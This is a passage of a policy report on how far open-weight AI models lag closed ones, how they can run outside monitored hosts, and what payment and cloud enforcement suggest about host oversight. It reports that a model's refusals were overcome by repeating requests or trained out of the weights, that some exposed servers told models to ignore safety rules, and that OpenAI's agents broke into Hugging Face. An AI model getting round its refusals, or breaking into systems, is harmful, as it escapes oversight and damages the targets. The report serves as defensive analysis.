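*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2025 was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports a similar lag using a different index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, ran their own tests of GLM-5.2. The later estimates come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its research.

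| Source | Date | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
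| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's two figures come from different kinds of test. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But agents have to carry out long plans, so the seven-month figure may be the better guide to agents.

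By AISI's measure, the lag had been 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's October figure looks like a partial reversal, but the two figures can't establish a trend because Epoch AI's covers a newer model, GLM-5.3, on a different set of tests.

An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, level with a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. CAISI found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. These comparisons also leave out stronger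 models that developers haven't released.

Open-weight models lack most of the safeguards that hosts provide. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2's own safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, and it blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models CAISI compared it with. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals. An operator with the weights can also train the refusals out. Ansari notes that this leaves only whatever controls exist outside the model.

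### What it takes to run a capable agent at home

The strongest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte per parameter, it can hold a model of at most about 60 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the agent's conversation also takes up memory.

The table shows how many of these cards are needed just to hold two of the leading models of July 2026. It uses a price of $2,500 a card, slightly above what the RTX 5090 cost in August 2025, and leaves out the cost of computers, networking and electricity.

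| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Cards | Cost of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 975 billion | 488 GB | 16 | $40,000 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 | $110,000 |

An operator can spend less by keeping most of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs far more slowly, and the delays accumulate over an agent's long tasks.

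Renting chips is cheaper than buying them for a short operation. Kimi K3 would fit on 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If these cost $3 an hour each, the operator would pay $54 an hour and take about 12 weeks to spend as much as the gaming cards cost. Using a commercial host is cheaper still. AISI put the cost of 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. At $46 each, $40,000 would pay for about 870 attempts.

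Most operators who want an open-weight model therefore have a good financial reason to use a host. An operator who buys the hardware anyway is probably paying for privacy or freedom from bans. A host that doesn't monitor offers a harmful operator almost the same freedom at a fraction of the price.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, could match the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months at that time, so models that fit on one card were perhaps three to nine months behind the best open-weight models. Epoch AI warned that the lag may be longer in real use, because developers more often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

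A later forecast is less optimistic about small models. In a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. That would put home users about 18 months behind the best open-weight models, and about 22 months behind closed models in cybersecurity if GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. Osman calls the prediction conservative. Agent tasks expose weaknesses that benchmarks miss, so for agents a lag of one to two years behind closed models seems more likely than six months, but nobody has measured it directly.

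### Servers left open to the internet

An operator who can't afford the hardware to run a model may be able to use somebody else's. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, has no built-in login. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach it, but changing one setting or installing it in one common way opens it to the internet. Anyone who finds the address can then use the model, delete it or install another one.

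For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet's IPv4 addresses every day for a year, until February 2026. They found open Ollama servers at 152,137 addresses, but only 16,059 of these were active on the last day. About a quarter of all the addresses appeared on only one day, while a tenth appeared on 90 days or more. The yearly total probably overstates the number of machines, because a machine can change its address.

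Most of these servers would make poor substitutes for a commercial host. The most common model, found on about 6,400 servers a day by January 2026, was a version of SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, which is far too small to run a capable agent.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a similar survey, conducted with the internet-scanning company Censys, that found 175,108 servers over 293 days. About 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of the activity. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers. At least 201 servers had standing instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

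Just under half of the servers advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk because an outsider could make a model act on the server owner's systems. That may overstate the danger, because in Ollama the label means only that a model can write tool calls, not that an agent program is connected to run them. However, an attacker who has their own agent program could connect it to one of these models and use it while the server's owner pays for the electricity.

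Often a company can still help. Ten cloud and hosting firms, led by Alibaba Cloud, accounted for 47% of the daily sightings of open Ollama servers that Xu and colleagues recorded. These firms could scan their own networks for such servers and warn the customers running them. Warnings alone may not achieve much, since fewer than 3% of the addresses running versions with known security flaws had upgraded by the end of the study. Requiring a password by default would help more, because it would protect new servers whose owners never read a warning.

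Many of the other servers are in homes. SentinelLABS counted 56% of them on the networks of telecom companies, including home internet providers, but another way of sorting the same data put 32% on those networks and 32% on those of the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of them.

Neither survey measures how much harmful use is local. A criminal who sets up Ollama properly doesn't appear in either, and most of the people who do appear probably just made a mistake setting it up.

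### Who remains when there is no host

People often call a model "self-hosted" whenever no company sells access to it by the token, but another company may still own the machine.

| Where the model runs | Who else is involved | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own computer | Nobody who supplies the model or the hardware | Nothing; only the websites and victims the agent contacts can respond |
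| Somebody else's open server | Its owner, and often a cloud company | Close the server once they notice |
| Machines rented from a cloud company | The cloud company | Identify the customer, keep billing records and switch the machines off |
| Graphics cards rented through a marketplace | The marketplace and the card's owner | Close the account; the card's owner may also be able to inspect the machine |
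| A network of volunteers' computers | The volunteers, and whoever keeps the list of them | Refuse to take part, usually without knowing what the agent is doing |

If a victim reports an attack from one of a cloud company's addresses, the company can identify the customer and stop the machine without knowing what the machine was running. Egan and Heim's full identity checks wouldn't apply to a customer spending $54 an hour, but the light checks they suggested for everyone else would be enough at the larger companies. Card marketplaces are harder to cover because some accept cryptocurrency and many of the card owners are private individuals.

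In a decentralised network, no single company runs the whole model. Petals, a research project, gives each volunteer's computer a few of the model's layers. The operator's request passes from one computer to the next as a long list of numbers, and the last computer returns a result. A volunteer near the start of the chain might be able to reconstruct some of the text, but volunteers have no obvious reason to look and no customer account they could close. The public network depends on a shared list of volunteers, and whoever maintains that list could exclude an abusive user, but anyone can start a private network with the same software.

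Decentralised networks are slow, because every fragment of a word has to cross the internet several times. An agent that needs 50 long answers would take much longer than with an ordinary host. Lax hosts are also cheap, so these networks seem unlikely to attract many harmful operators soon, although that could change if commercial hosts became much stricter.

### How much time the gap buys

The lag supports two different conclusions about oversight. The first is that hosts will keep covering the gravest risks, because the most capable agents at any time run on closed models. Scores may understate their advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. The difference would be larger in an attack that needs hundreds of correct steps.

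The opposing conclusion is that oversight of any particular danger lasts only a short time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could already do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Cyber ability like that of Opus 4.6 was available only through hosts for about four months, from February to June 2026. After that, anyone could rent machines and run GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. If Osman is right, cloud companies will keep some influence over most people using that level of ability until late 2027, when a model that capable will fit on a gaming graphics card.

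Both conclusions are correct, and which matters more depends on the kind of harm. In software, defenders can use a stronger closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good, which is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time. But the fixes have to reach users quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If defenders fix flaws faster but distribute the fixes at the same speed, they may give attackers more fixes to turn into attacks.

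A software update cannot protect people from a biological weapon. If a model can give a novice the help they lack to make one, the danger begins when people can run that model without supervision, and a stronger hosted model does little to reduce it. A lag of a few months between hosted and downloadable models only postpones the danger, unless governments use the time for slower measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

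Downloadable models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but a company with skilled staff, like Hugging Face, benefits from a model that it can use on confidential logs and that no provider can withdraw during an emergency.

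Neither hubs nor hosts can recall a published model, so the best time to prevent misuse is before release. Relatively few developers decide whether to release these models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families by every measure in SentinelLABS's survey. But The Next Web reports that the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks so far covers only certain closed models.

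### An illustrative estimate of coverage

An example shows how these limits combine. Suppose 100 harmful agents are at work and 80 of them use hosted models. If 70% of those 80 are on hosts that comply with rules on monitoring and enforcement, complying hosts serve 56. If these hosts detect half of the 56, and their response works in 90% of the 28 cases they detect, they stop about 25 of the original 100.

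Suppose that enforcement drives a third of the operators using hosts to local models. About 53 agents remain on hosts, and at the same percentages the hosts would stop about 17 of them. This assumes that operators leave strict and lax hosts at the same rate, which is optimistic, because an operator whose host never bans anyone has no reason to move. If everyone who left came from a complying host, the hosts would stop only about 13. They would also stop about 13 if those operators moved to lax hosts instead of local models.

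| Scenario | Hosted | Of those, on complying hosts | Of those, detected | Of those, stopped | Stopped, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 70% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| A third of hosted use becomes local, leaving all hosts equally | 53% | 70% | 50% | 90% | 17% |
| The same, but all of it leaves complying hosts | 53% | 55% | 50% | 90% | 13% |
| Starting point with better detection | 80% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 35% |
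| Tasks that only the strongest closed models can do | 100% | 95% | 50% | 90% | 43% |

Better detection helps most because detection has the most room to improve. Perfect detection would double the starting figure to 50%, while a perfect response would raise it only to 28%. The last row is higher because an operator who needs the strongest model can't run it at home, and few companies are allowed to host it.

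All of these inputs are guesses, though some would be easier to replace with evidence than others. Hosts could estimate their detection rate by staging harmful sessions and counting how many their systems catch, at least for the kinds of misuse they think to stage. A regulator could find out which hosts monitor and how much traffic each carries. The complying hosts' share of traffic would probably overstate their share of harmful use, because harmful operators look for lax hosts.

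The 90% figure for effective response looks optimistic because some banned users easily return with stolen keys. Comparing banned accounts across providers, as suggested earlier, could at least show how far below 90% the rate must be.

The share of AI misuse that involves hosted models is the hardest figure to estimate, because most known cases come from the reports of companies that host models, and those companies can't see what people do on their own machines. Police could improve the estimate by recording any AI models they find whenever they seize a suspect's computer.

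The calculation also counts every agent equally, so an agent that sends clumsy scam emails counts as much as one that shuts down a hospital. If a few agents cause most of the damage, the share of harm that hosts prevent depends mainly on whether the people running those agents need a model they can't download.

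## What payment processors achieved, and at what cost

Researchers have measured what happened when banks and card networks tried to cut off online sellers of counterfeit drugs and software. Nobody has measured the effects of similar joint action by AI hosts against harmful customers.

### How a card payment works

When someone pays online by card, the merchant sends the card details to its own bank, called the acquiring bank. This bank uses a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to ask the customer's bank to approve the payment. A separate payment processor often does the technical work, and sales firms often recruit merchants for the acquiring bank (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012). The acquiring bank has to cover refunds if a merchant disappears, so it commonly holds back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days.

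The networks control sellers through the banks. If a trademark owner complains about a shop, the network warns the shop's bank of a possible fine. The bank must then contest the complaint, stop the sales or face escalating fines, according to Krebs on Security (2012).

| In card payments | What it does | Nearest counterpart in model access |
|---|---|---|
| Card network | Sets rules for banks and fines them | The developer of a closed model, which sets terms for hosts |
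| Acquiring bank | Holds the merchant's account and is liable for it | Inference provider |
| Payment processor | Signs up merchants and passes on their payments | Routing service or authorised reseller |
| Merchant that secretly processes other sellers' payments | Hides who is really selling | Shadow API |
| Merchant | Needs the account to do business | Operator |
| Customer's bank | Can refuse to pay particular merchants or banks | None; the websites an agent visits come closest |

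No company has the card network's position for open-weight models whose licences set no terms for hosts.

### Cutting off sellers of counterfeit goods

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the part of the spam business that sellers would find hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and traced many of them to 45 sales programmes for drugs, software and imitation luxury goods. Each programme ran the shops, arranged the banking and paid spammers a commission.

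The researchers then attempted 120 purchases. Of these, 76 went far enough to identify the seller's bank, and they involved only 13 banks. Three of those banks served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. That figure is a share of spam messages, so the three banks' share of sales could have been different.

Sellers could register a new web address for under a dollar and rent a server for $30 a month, but the researchers found nobody who would open a merchant account in less than five days. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list. Very few of the world's thousands of banks wanted these customers.

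Levchenko and colleagues could only predict that closing the accounts would work. Trademark owners soon began complaining to the card networks in large numbers, which let McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, test the prediction. Over about two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 counterfeit software programmes, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account disappeared within 30 days.

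The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order after a merchant account went out of use, split by whether anyone had complained about that account.

| Next order | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
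| No later order succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, which was expensive because the old bank often kept the money it had held back, in many cases more than $1 million. But complaints don't seem to have stopped many pharmacies from taking cards. The researchers could not buy again from the pharmacies behind 13% of the accounts with complaints, compared with 18% of the others. Complaints look more effective against software sellers, although the 38% figure for them comes from only 16 accounts. The trademark owners also chose their targets, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

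The sellers' messages are stronger evidence that the software campaign worked. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, dates the start of Microsoft's complaints to November 2011. That month one seller told its advertisers that its bank had suddenly frozen its accounts, and another closed while it looked for a new bank. A Latvian bank that served some of these sellers collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, so the complaints didn't cause all the disruption. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because the software company targeted every programme and then each new account. Complaints about pharmacies were less systematic.

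### How the sellers adapted

Two software programmes kept their accounts by removing the complaining company's products and selling other companies' software instead. Only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse, and the other owners hadn't organised. Some pharmacies similarly replaced brand names such as Viagra with generic names.

Sellers also lied about their business. Banks give each merchant a code for what it sells, and in 2010 almost 90% of the pharmacy payments had the correct one. Visa then classed pharmacy codes as high risk. By mid-2012 close to 70% of the payments had the wrong code, with pharmacies posing as grocers or cosmetics shops. One programme selling software took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Any AI provider that decides how closely to check customers by asking what they do should expect some of them to lie too.

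A complaint required a test purchase to identify the seller's bank, so sellers tried to avoid selling to investigators. Fourteen pharmacy programmes phoned customers to confirm orders. Some asked for scans of a driving licence, and one asked for a prescription. These checks also put off real customers. After one programme began asking for photo ID, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. McCoy (2016) reported that dishonest payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers. Shadow APIs could take similar measures if AI companies made test purchases to find their accounts, though a seller that demanded ID from strangers would probably lose many of its customers.

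Few customers were willing to pay without a card. Some programmes tried PayPal, Western Union or Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, but McCoy and colleagues report that these didn't save the software sellers.

### How well intermediaries check their customers

A merchant account is harder to replace if banks identify who is applying for the next one. Governments have required identity checks for decades. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested these checks by posing as customers.

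*Global Shell Games* (Sharman 2014) describes a test of firms that set up shell companies, which can hold money or property but have no real business. International rules require these firms to identify a company's real owner. The researchers invented 21 consultants and emailed thousands of firms to ask what documents the firms would require. Each firm received an email from a randomly chosen consultant. Some seemed harmless, and others looked like possible corrupt officials or terrorist financiers.

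Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,456 emails. *Overall compliance, tax havens, OECD and developing countries* (2014) reports that 48.2% of the replies didn't require certified identity documents and 22.1% didn't require photo ID. Firms mostly treated risky and harmless customers alike, although they were warier of possible terrorist financing. Offering to pay extra made firms less likely to follow the rules, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014).

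Firms in tax havens followed the rules much more often than firms in rich countries. Findley and colleagues attribute this to international pressure on tax havens since the late 1990s, which suggests that outside pressure can improve intermediaries' compliance. Inspectors who only read a country's laws would have missed the difference. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared firms' behaviour with their countries' official ratings from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules. The ratings for identifying companies' owners explained less than 4% of the variation between firms. A regulator that wanted to know whether AI hosts check their customers would learn more by sending test customers than by reading the hosts' policies.

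The team then tested banks by setting up 12 real companies in places with different reputations, including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands and Pakistan, and asking about 5,000 banks for accounts. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early draft of the study, reports 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. About three-quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless enquiry beforehand, so silence usually didn't mean that a bank had spotted a risk.

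The draft describes the banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk". The abstract of the final paper, reproduced in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, calls them moderately responsive, though the effects were small. About a third of the replies that asked for identification didn't specify that it had to be the real owner's, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). A criminal could therefore have sent an assistant's passport. The study mainly measures what banks required by email, so some of these banks might have asked for more before opening an account.

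In the draft's results, banks that reacted to the riskiest companies refused or ignored them more often, rather than asking them for more documents. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks follow fixed routines, which would also explain why offering them much more business made no difference. AI companies' tiers of checks depend on staff or software checking some customers more closely than others, which these banks mostly didn't do.

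### How much criminal money the rules stop

Pol (2020) estimates in *Anti-money laundering* that the rules against money laundering affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. He calculates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud*, 2021). The United Nations put the success rate at 0.2% in 2011, according to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand finance site.

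The $3 trillion figure is the weakest. *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* (Levi, Reuter and Haliday, 2018) argues that no credible estimates exist of how much money criminals launder, worldwide or in any one country. Joffe Trust's *Measuring the scale of UK money laundering* (2026) reports that participants in a discussion thought the total might be impossible to measure. Pol also warns that the data are poorly validated. Even the cost is uncertain. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* cites an estimate of just over $200 billion for 2023, well below the $274 billion that Egan and Heim cite for 2022.

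But even if criminals made only a tenth of what Pol assumes, authorities would be intercepting just 1% of it. A more serious problem is that the interception rate doesn't measure deterrence. A bank that makes a fraudster give up, or spend half the proceeds on hiding the rest, has done something useful without recovering any money. The counterfeit software campaign would look like a failure by Pol's measure, because its main effect was to stop sales.

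Other researchers doubt that deterrence has achieved much either. Peter Reuter and Mirko Nazzari, quoted in Coda Story, call it "uncontested" that the system has failed to reduce profitable crime or money laundering. Judge and Kashyap (2024) are more cautious in *Anti-Money Laundering*. They conclude that the US system is expensive and "seems far from effective", but that its effects are hard to measure.

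The card networks' narrower campaign has better evidence behind it than the general duty on banks. Trademark owners complained about particular accounts, could prove with a test purchase what the seller was doing, and could check whether the account had closed. Banks looking for criminal money have to watch every customer, and they rarely find out whether a customer they reported was guilty. An AI host that investigates a victim's report is more like the card networks, while one that scans all its traffic for harmful agents is more like the banks.

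### Why lawful customers lose their accounts

Suppose a host earns $50 a year from each small customer, and one customer in 10,000 causes harm for which a regulator fines the host $1 million. The fine averages $100 per customer, so the host would do better to refuse all 10,000, although 9,999 of them are harmless. Even a perfect check would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $50 per customer.

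The host loses $50 by refusing an honest customer, but the customer may lose their business. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *The least effective policy* points out that enforcement against money laundering concentrates on penalising private companies that break the rules. If regulators never penalise a company for wrongly refusing someone, it has good reason to refuse whole groups of people. This is called over-compliance or, when banks do it, de-risking.

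Payment companies can over-comply even when no law requires them to act. In December 2010 PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, days after it began publishing secret US diplomatic cables. No court had ruled against WikiLeaks over the cables. WikiLeaks later said it had lost 95% of its revenue. It turned to Bitcoin, which its supporters had more reason to learn about than buyers of cheap pills did. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor, Visa's partner there, to start taking donations again. Meanwhile, McCoy and colleagues had found that Valitor processed four of their orders from the illicit pharmacies.

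Officials can also cause over-compliance by telling banks which customers look risky. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, issuing more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors it suspected of handling money for fraudulent merchants. Many of its targets served online payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had already published a list of high-risk merchants that included gun and tobacco sellers alongside Ponzi schemes.

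Some lawful businesses said that their banks had dropped them as a result. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department announced in 2017 that the operation was over. The FDIC's inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, but found that some bank executives thought the agency wanted them to avoid those merchants. That belief could be enough to make a bank close an account, even if the agency didn't intend it.

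Three cases in 2025 concerned sexual content:

- Civitai's card processor dropped it in May, the same month that Civitai banned models of real people. Civitai said the processor objected to AI-generated sexual images that were legal and moderated.
- Steam, the largest shop for computer games, removed hundreds of sexual games in July and banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks.
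- Itch.io, a smaller games site, hid all its adult games from search the same month, after an Australian campaign group wrote to payment companies about games depicting rape and incest. It started to restore the free ones about a week later.

Civitai's ban shows that this pressure can do some good. Itch.io's response was much cruder. It hid thousands of games unrelated to the complaint because it risked losing its ability to take payments before it could review them all.

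It was also hard to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard said that it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that processors and their banks had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage the brand. A game developer would have had nobody to appeal to. An AI agent's operator could easily end up in the same position if a model developer pressured a host, the host pressured a router, and the router closed the operator's account.

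### The US backlash

"Debanking", the closing of lawful customers' accounts by banks, became a political issue in the United States, particularly among conservatives and cryptocurrency companies. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing regulators to stop considering "reputation risk", the danger that a customer might damage a bank's good name. The order also directed them to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. Mercatus Center's *Why Government Shouldn’t Regulate Reputation Risk at Banks* argues that rules on matters such as capital and fraud already protect banks' reputations.

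In December 2025 a federal regulator reported that nine large banks had restricted services to lawful industries, including firearms and oil exploration, between 2020 and 2023. Fear of penalties can't explain all of these restrictions, because some banks had publicly adopted environmental policies against funding fossil fuels. But the order addresses a real problem with judging customers by reputation risk, which is that almost any unpopular customer poses some.

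Banks may become afraid to act even on good evidence. Banks and AI hosts often have to close accounts before a court has convicted anyone. They can defend a closure more easily if they can point to something the customer did, such as selling fake drugs or sending an agent into someone else's network. A host that closed the account of a gun shop's customer-service agent because the shop sells guns would have no such defence.

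### Whether the comparison holds for agents

Card networks have power over sellers because sellers need to take money from strangers. A pharmacy that switched to Bitcoin had to persuade thousands of customers to switch too, but an operator can move an agent to another model without persuading anyone. Every card payment also has to pass through a regulated bank, whereas an operator with enough hardware can download a model and run it without a host.

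Operators who keep using hosts can also replace an account much more easily than a merchant can.

| What has to be replaced | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A web address | Minutes | Under $1 in bulk |
| A merchant account for risky goods | At least five days, often weeks | Set-up fees and any revenue the old bank keeps, sometimes over $1 million |
| An account with a routing service | Minutes | $5 of credit |
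| Venice access through a new cryptocurrency wallet | Seconds | Nothing beyond the price of the requests |
| Anthropic's approved access for security work | Two days to two weeks or more, if Anthropic approves it again | Fresh identity checks and evidence |

Levchenko and colleagues considered web addresses a poor target because spammers replaced them so easily, and an ordinary account with a routing service is closer to a web address than to a merchant account. Some of the pharmacies spread their sales over several banks, despite the expense, so that losing one wouldn't stop them. An operator can spread an agent's work over several accounts for a few dollars.

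Approved access to the strongest closed models looks much more like a merchant account. Few companies can grant it, applicants have to wait, and a banned customer can't download a substitute. Hosts could make the two more alike by asking for a deposit that the customer forfeits after serious misuse. But this would exclude people with little money, and a host that could keep the deposit would have an incentive to find misuse.

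It is also harder to prove what an agent's operator has done than to prove that a merchant sold counterfeits. Investigators could buy a fake watch and show it to the card network. Even if a canary leads an agent's victim to the right provider, it may be unclear from the session whether the agent was carrying out an attack or an authorised test.

The card networks' methods may work better against shadow APIs than against operators, because a reseller has to take payments from strangers, advertise to find them and keep an account open long enough to serve them. AI companies could make test purchases and report the accounts that receive the payments, which are usually on Alipay or WeChat. This would work only if the owners of Alipay and WeChat cooperated, and they answer to Chinese regulators, who have mostly left small sellers alone.

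## What cloud and internet infrastructure providers have done

Unlike payment companies, which can cut off a customer's income, cloud and network companies can take the customer offline. For decades they have dealt with complaints about spam, hacked websites and threats, mostly without reading what their customers store.

### How an abuse desk works

A customer who rents a server or a website agrees to an acceptable-use policy, which lists what the company forbids. Complaints about the customer go to the company's abuse desk. People can often find the desk's contact address in WHOIS, a public register of who holds each website name and block of network addresses. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff from 24 hosting companies and web agencies about what happens after a complaint arrives.

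Few of the companies had a fixed procedure. An employee typically looks at the website and at any evidence in the complaint, such as logs. Almost all the companies said they would remove the material if the site is spreading malware or phishing for passwords, and some might take the whole site offline. The companies also tell the customer.

Web hosts do much less about the security flaw that let an attacker in, because they consider fixing it the customer's responsibility. Earlier studies found that reporting a website's flaw led to a fix only about 20% to 30% of the time. Low fees and the number of sites hacked each day discourage hosts from doing more, so an abuse desk may have to clean up the same site repeatedly.

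A complaint can also reach a company that can't act on it. If a large host rents servers to a smaller one, WHOIS may list only the large host, which then has to forward the complaint. One small host told Stivala and colleagues that it received complaints only this way. Another host said many of its resellers don't allow it to touch their websites.

Cloudflare mostly protects websites that other companies host. Under its *Abuse Policy*, Cloudflare forwards complaints to the website's host or owner. People reporting threats can ask Cloudflare to withhold their names, which matters if the owner is the person threatening them.

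An abuse desk can check many complaints by opening a public web page. This doesn't work when the evidence is in a customer's private files, which was the problem Microsoft faced in the last case below.

### Three decisions to withdraw service

| | Amazon and Parler, 2021 | Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Posts encouraging violence, around the time of the attack on the US Capitol | Escalating threats on a harassment forum | A newspaper report of mass surveillance |
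| Who decided | Amazon | Cloudflare | Microsoft, during a review by an outside law firm |
| Time taken | About a day's notice, after weeks of complaints by Amazon's account | 12 days after a public campaign began | 50 days after the report |
| What the customer did next | Returned after about a month | Returned within weeks, with about half its former activity | Microsoft's announcement doesn't say |
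| The company's view of its power | It had a contractual right to suspend | Its decision was "dangerous", and legal process would normally be better | Companies decide which services to offer |

Parler was a social network popular with American conservatives. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said it had repeatedly complained to Parler about violent posts, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend the service the following night. Parler said this was the first it had heard of a breach.

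Parler acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence, but argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix the problem. The judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Another clause let AWS immediately suspend a customer in breach. The contract made Parler responsible for its users' posts, and Parler hadn't denied being in breach. The First Amendment didn't help Parler because it restricts governments, not private companies.

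By 21 January, the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones page running through a Russian-owned service, Rosenblatt reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (2021). Han, Kumar and Durumeric write in *On the Infrastructure Providers that Support Misinformation Websites* that Parler was offline for a month. Amazon's decision wasn't Parler's only problem, since Apple and Google had also removed its app from their stores.

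Cloudflare was much more reluctant to act against Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment. It protected the forum from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, but didn't host it. In August 2022 a member falsely told police that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers came to her home. She then started a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum.

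On 31 August Cloudflare published a policy against voluntarily withdrawing this kind of protection, but three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms. Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) says that threats on the forum had escalated over 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life", and that the police were moving too slowly. Cloudflare denied that the campaign was the direct reason for the block, and complained that companies have no way to get a quick legal decision in an emergency.

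Cloudflare predicted that the forum would find other suppliers. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) traced what happened. A Russian competitor protected the forum for two more days before dropping it. Other companies then dropped it too, including several of the 15 or so networks at the top of the internet's hierarchy. The forum went down completely for about a week in September and another in October, then came back and stayed up. About 87% of its casual users left, but half of its core members stayed.

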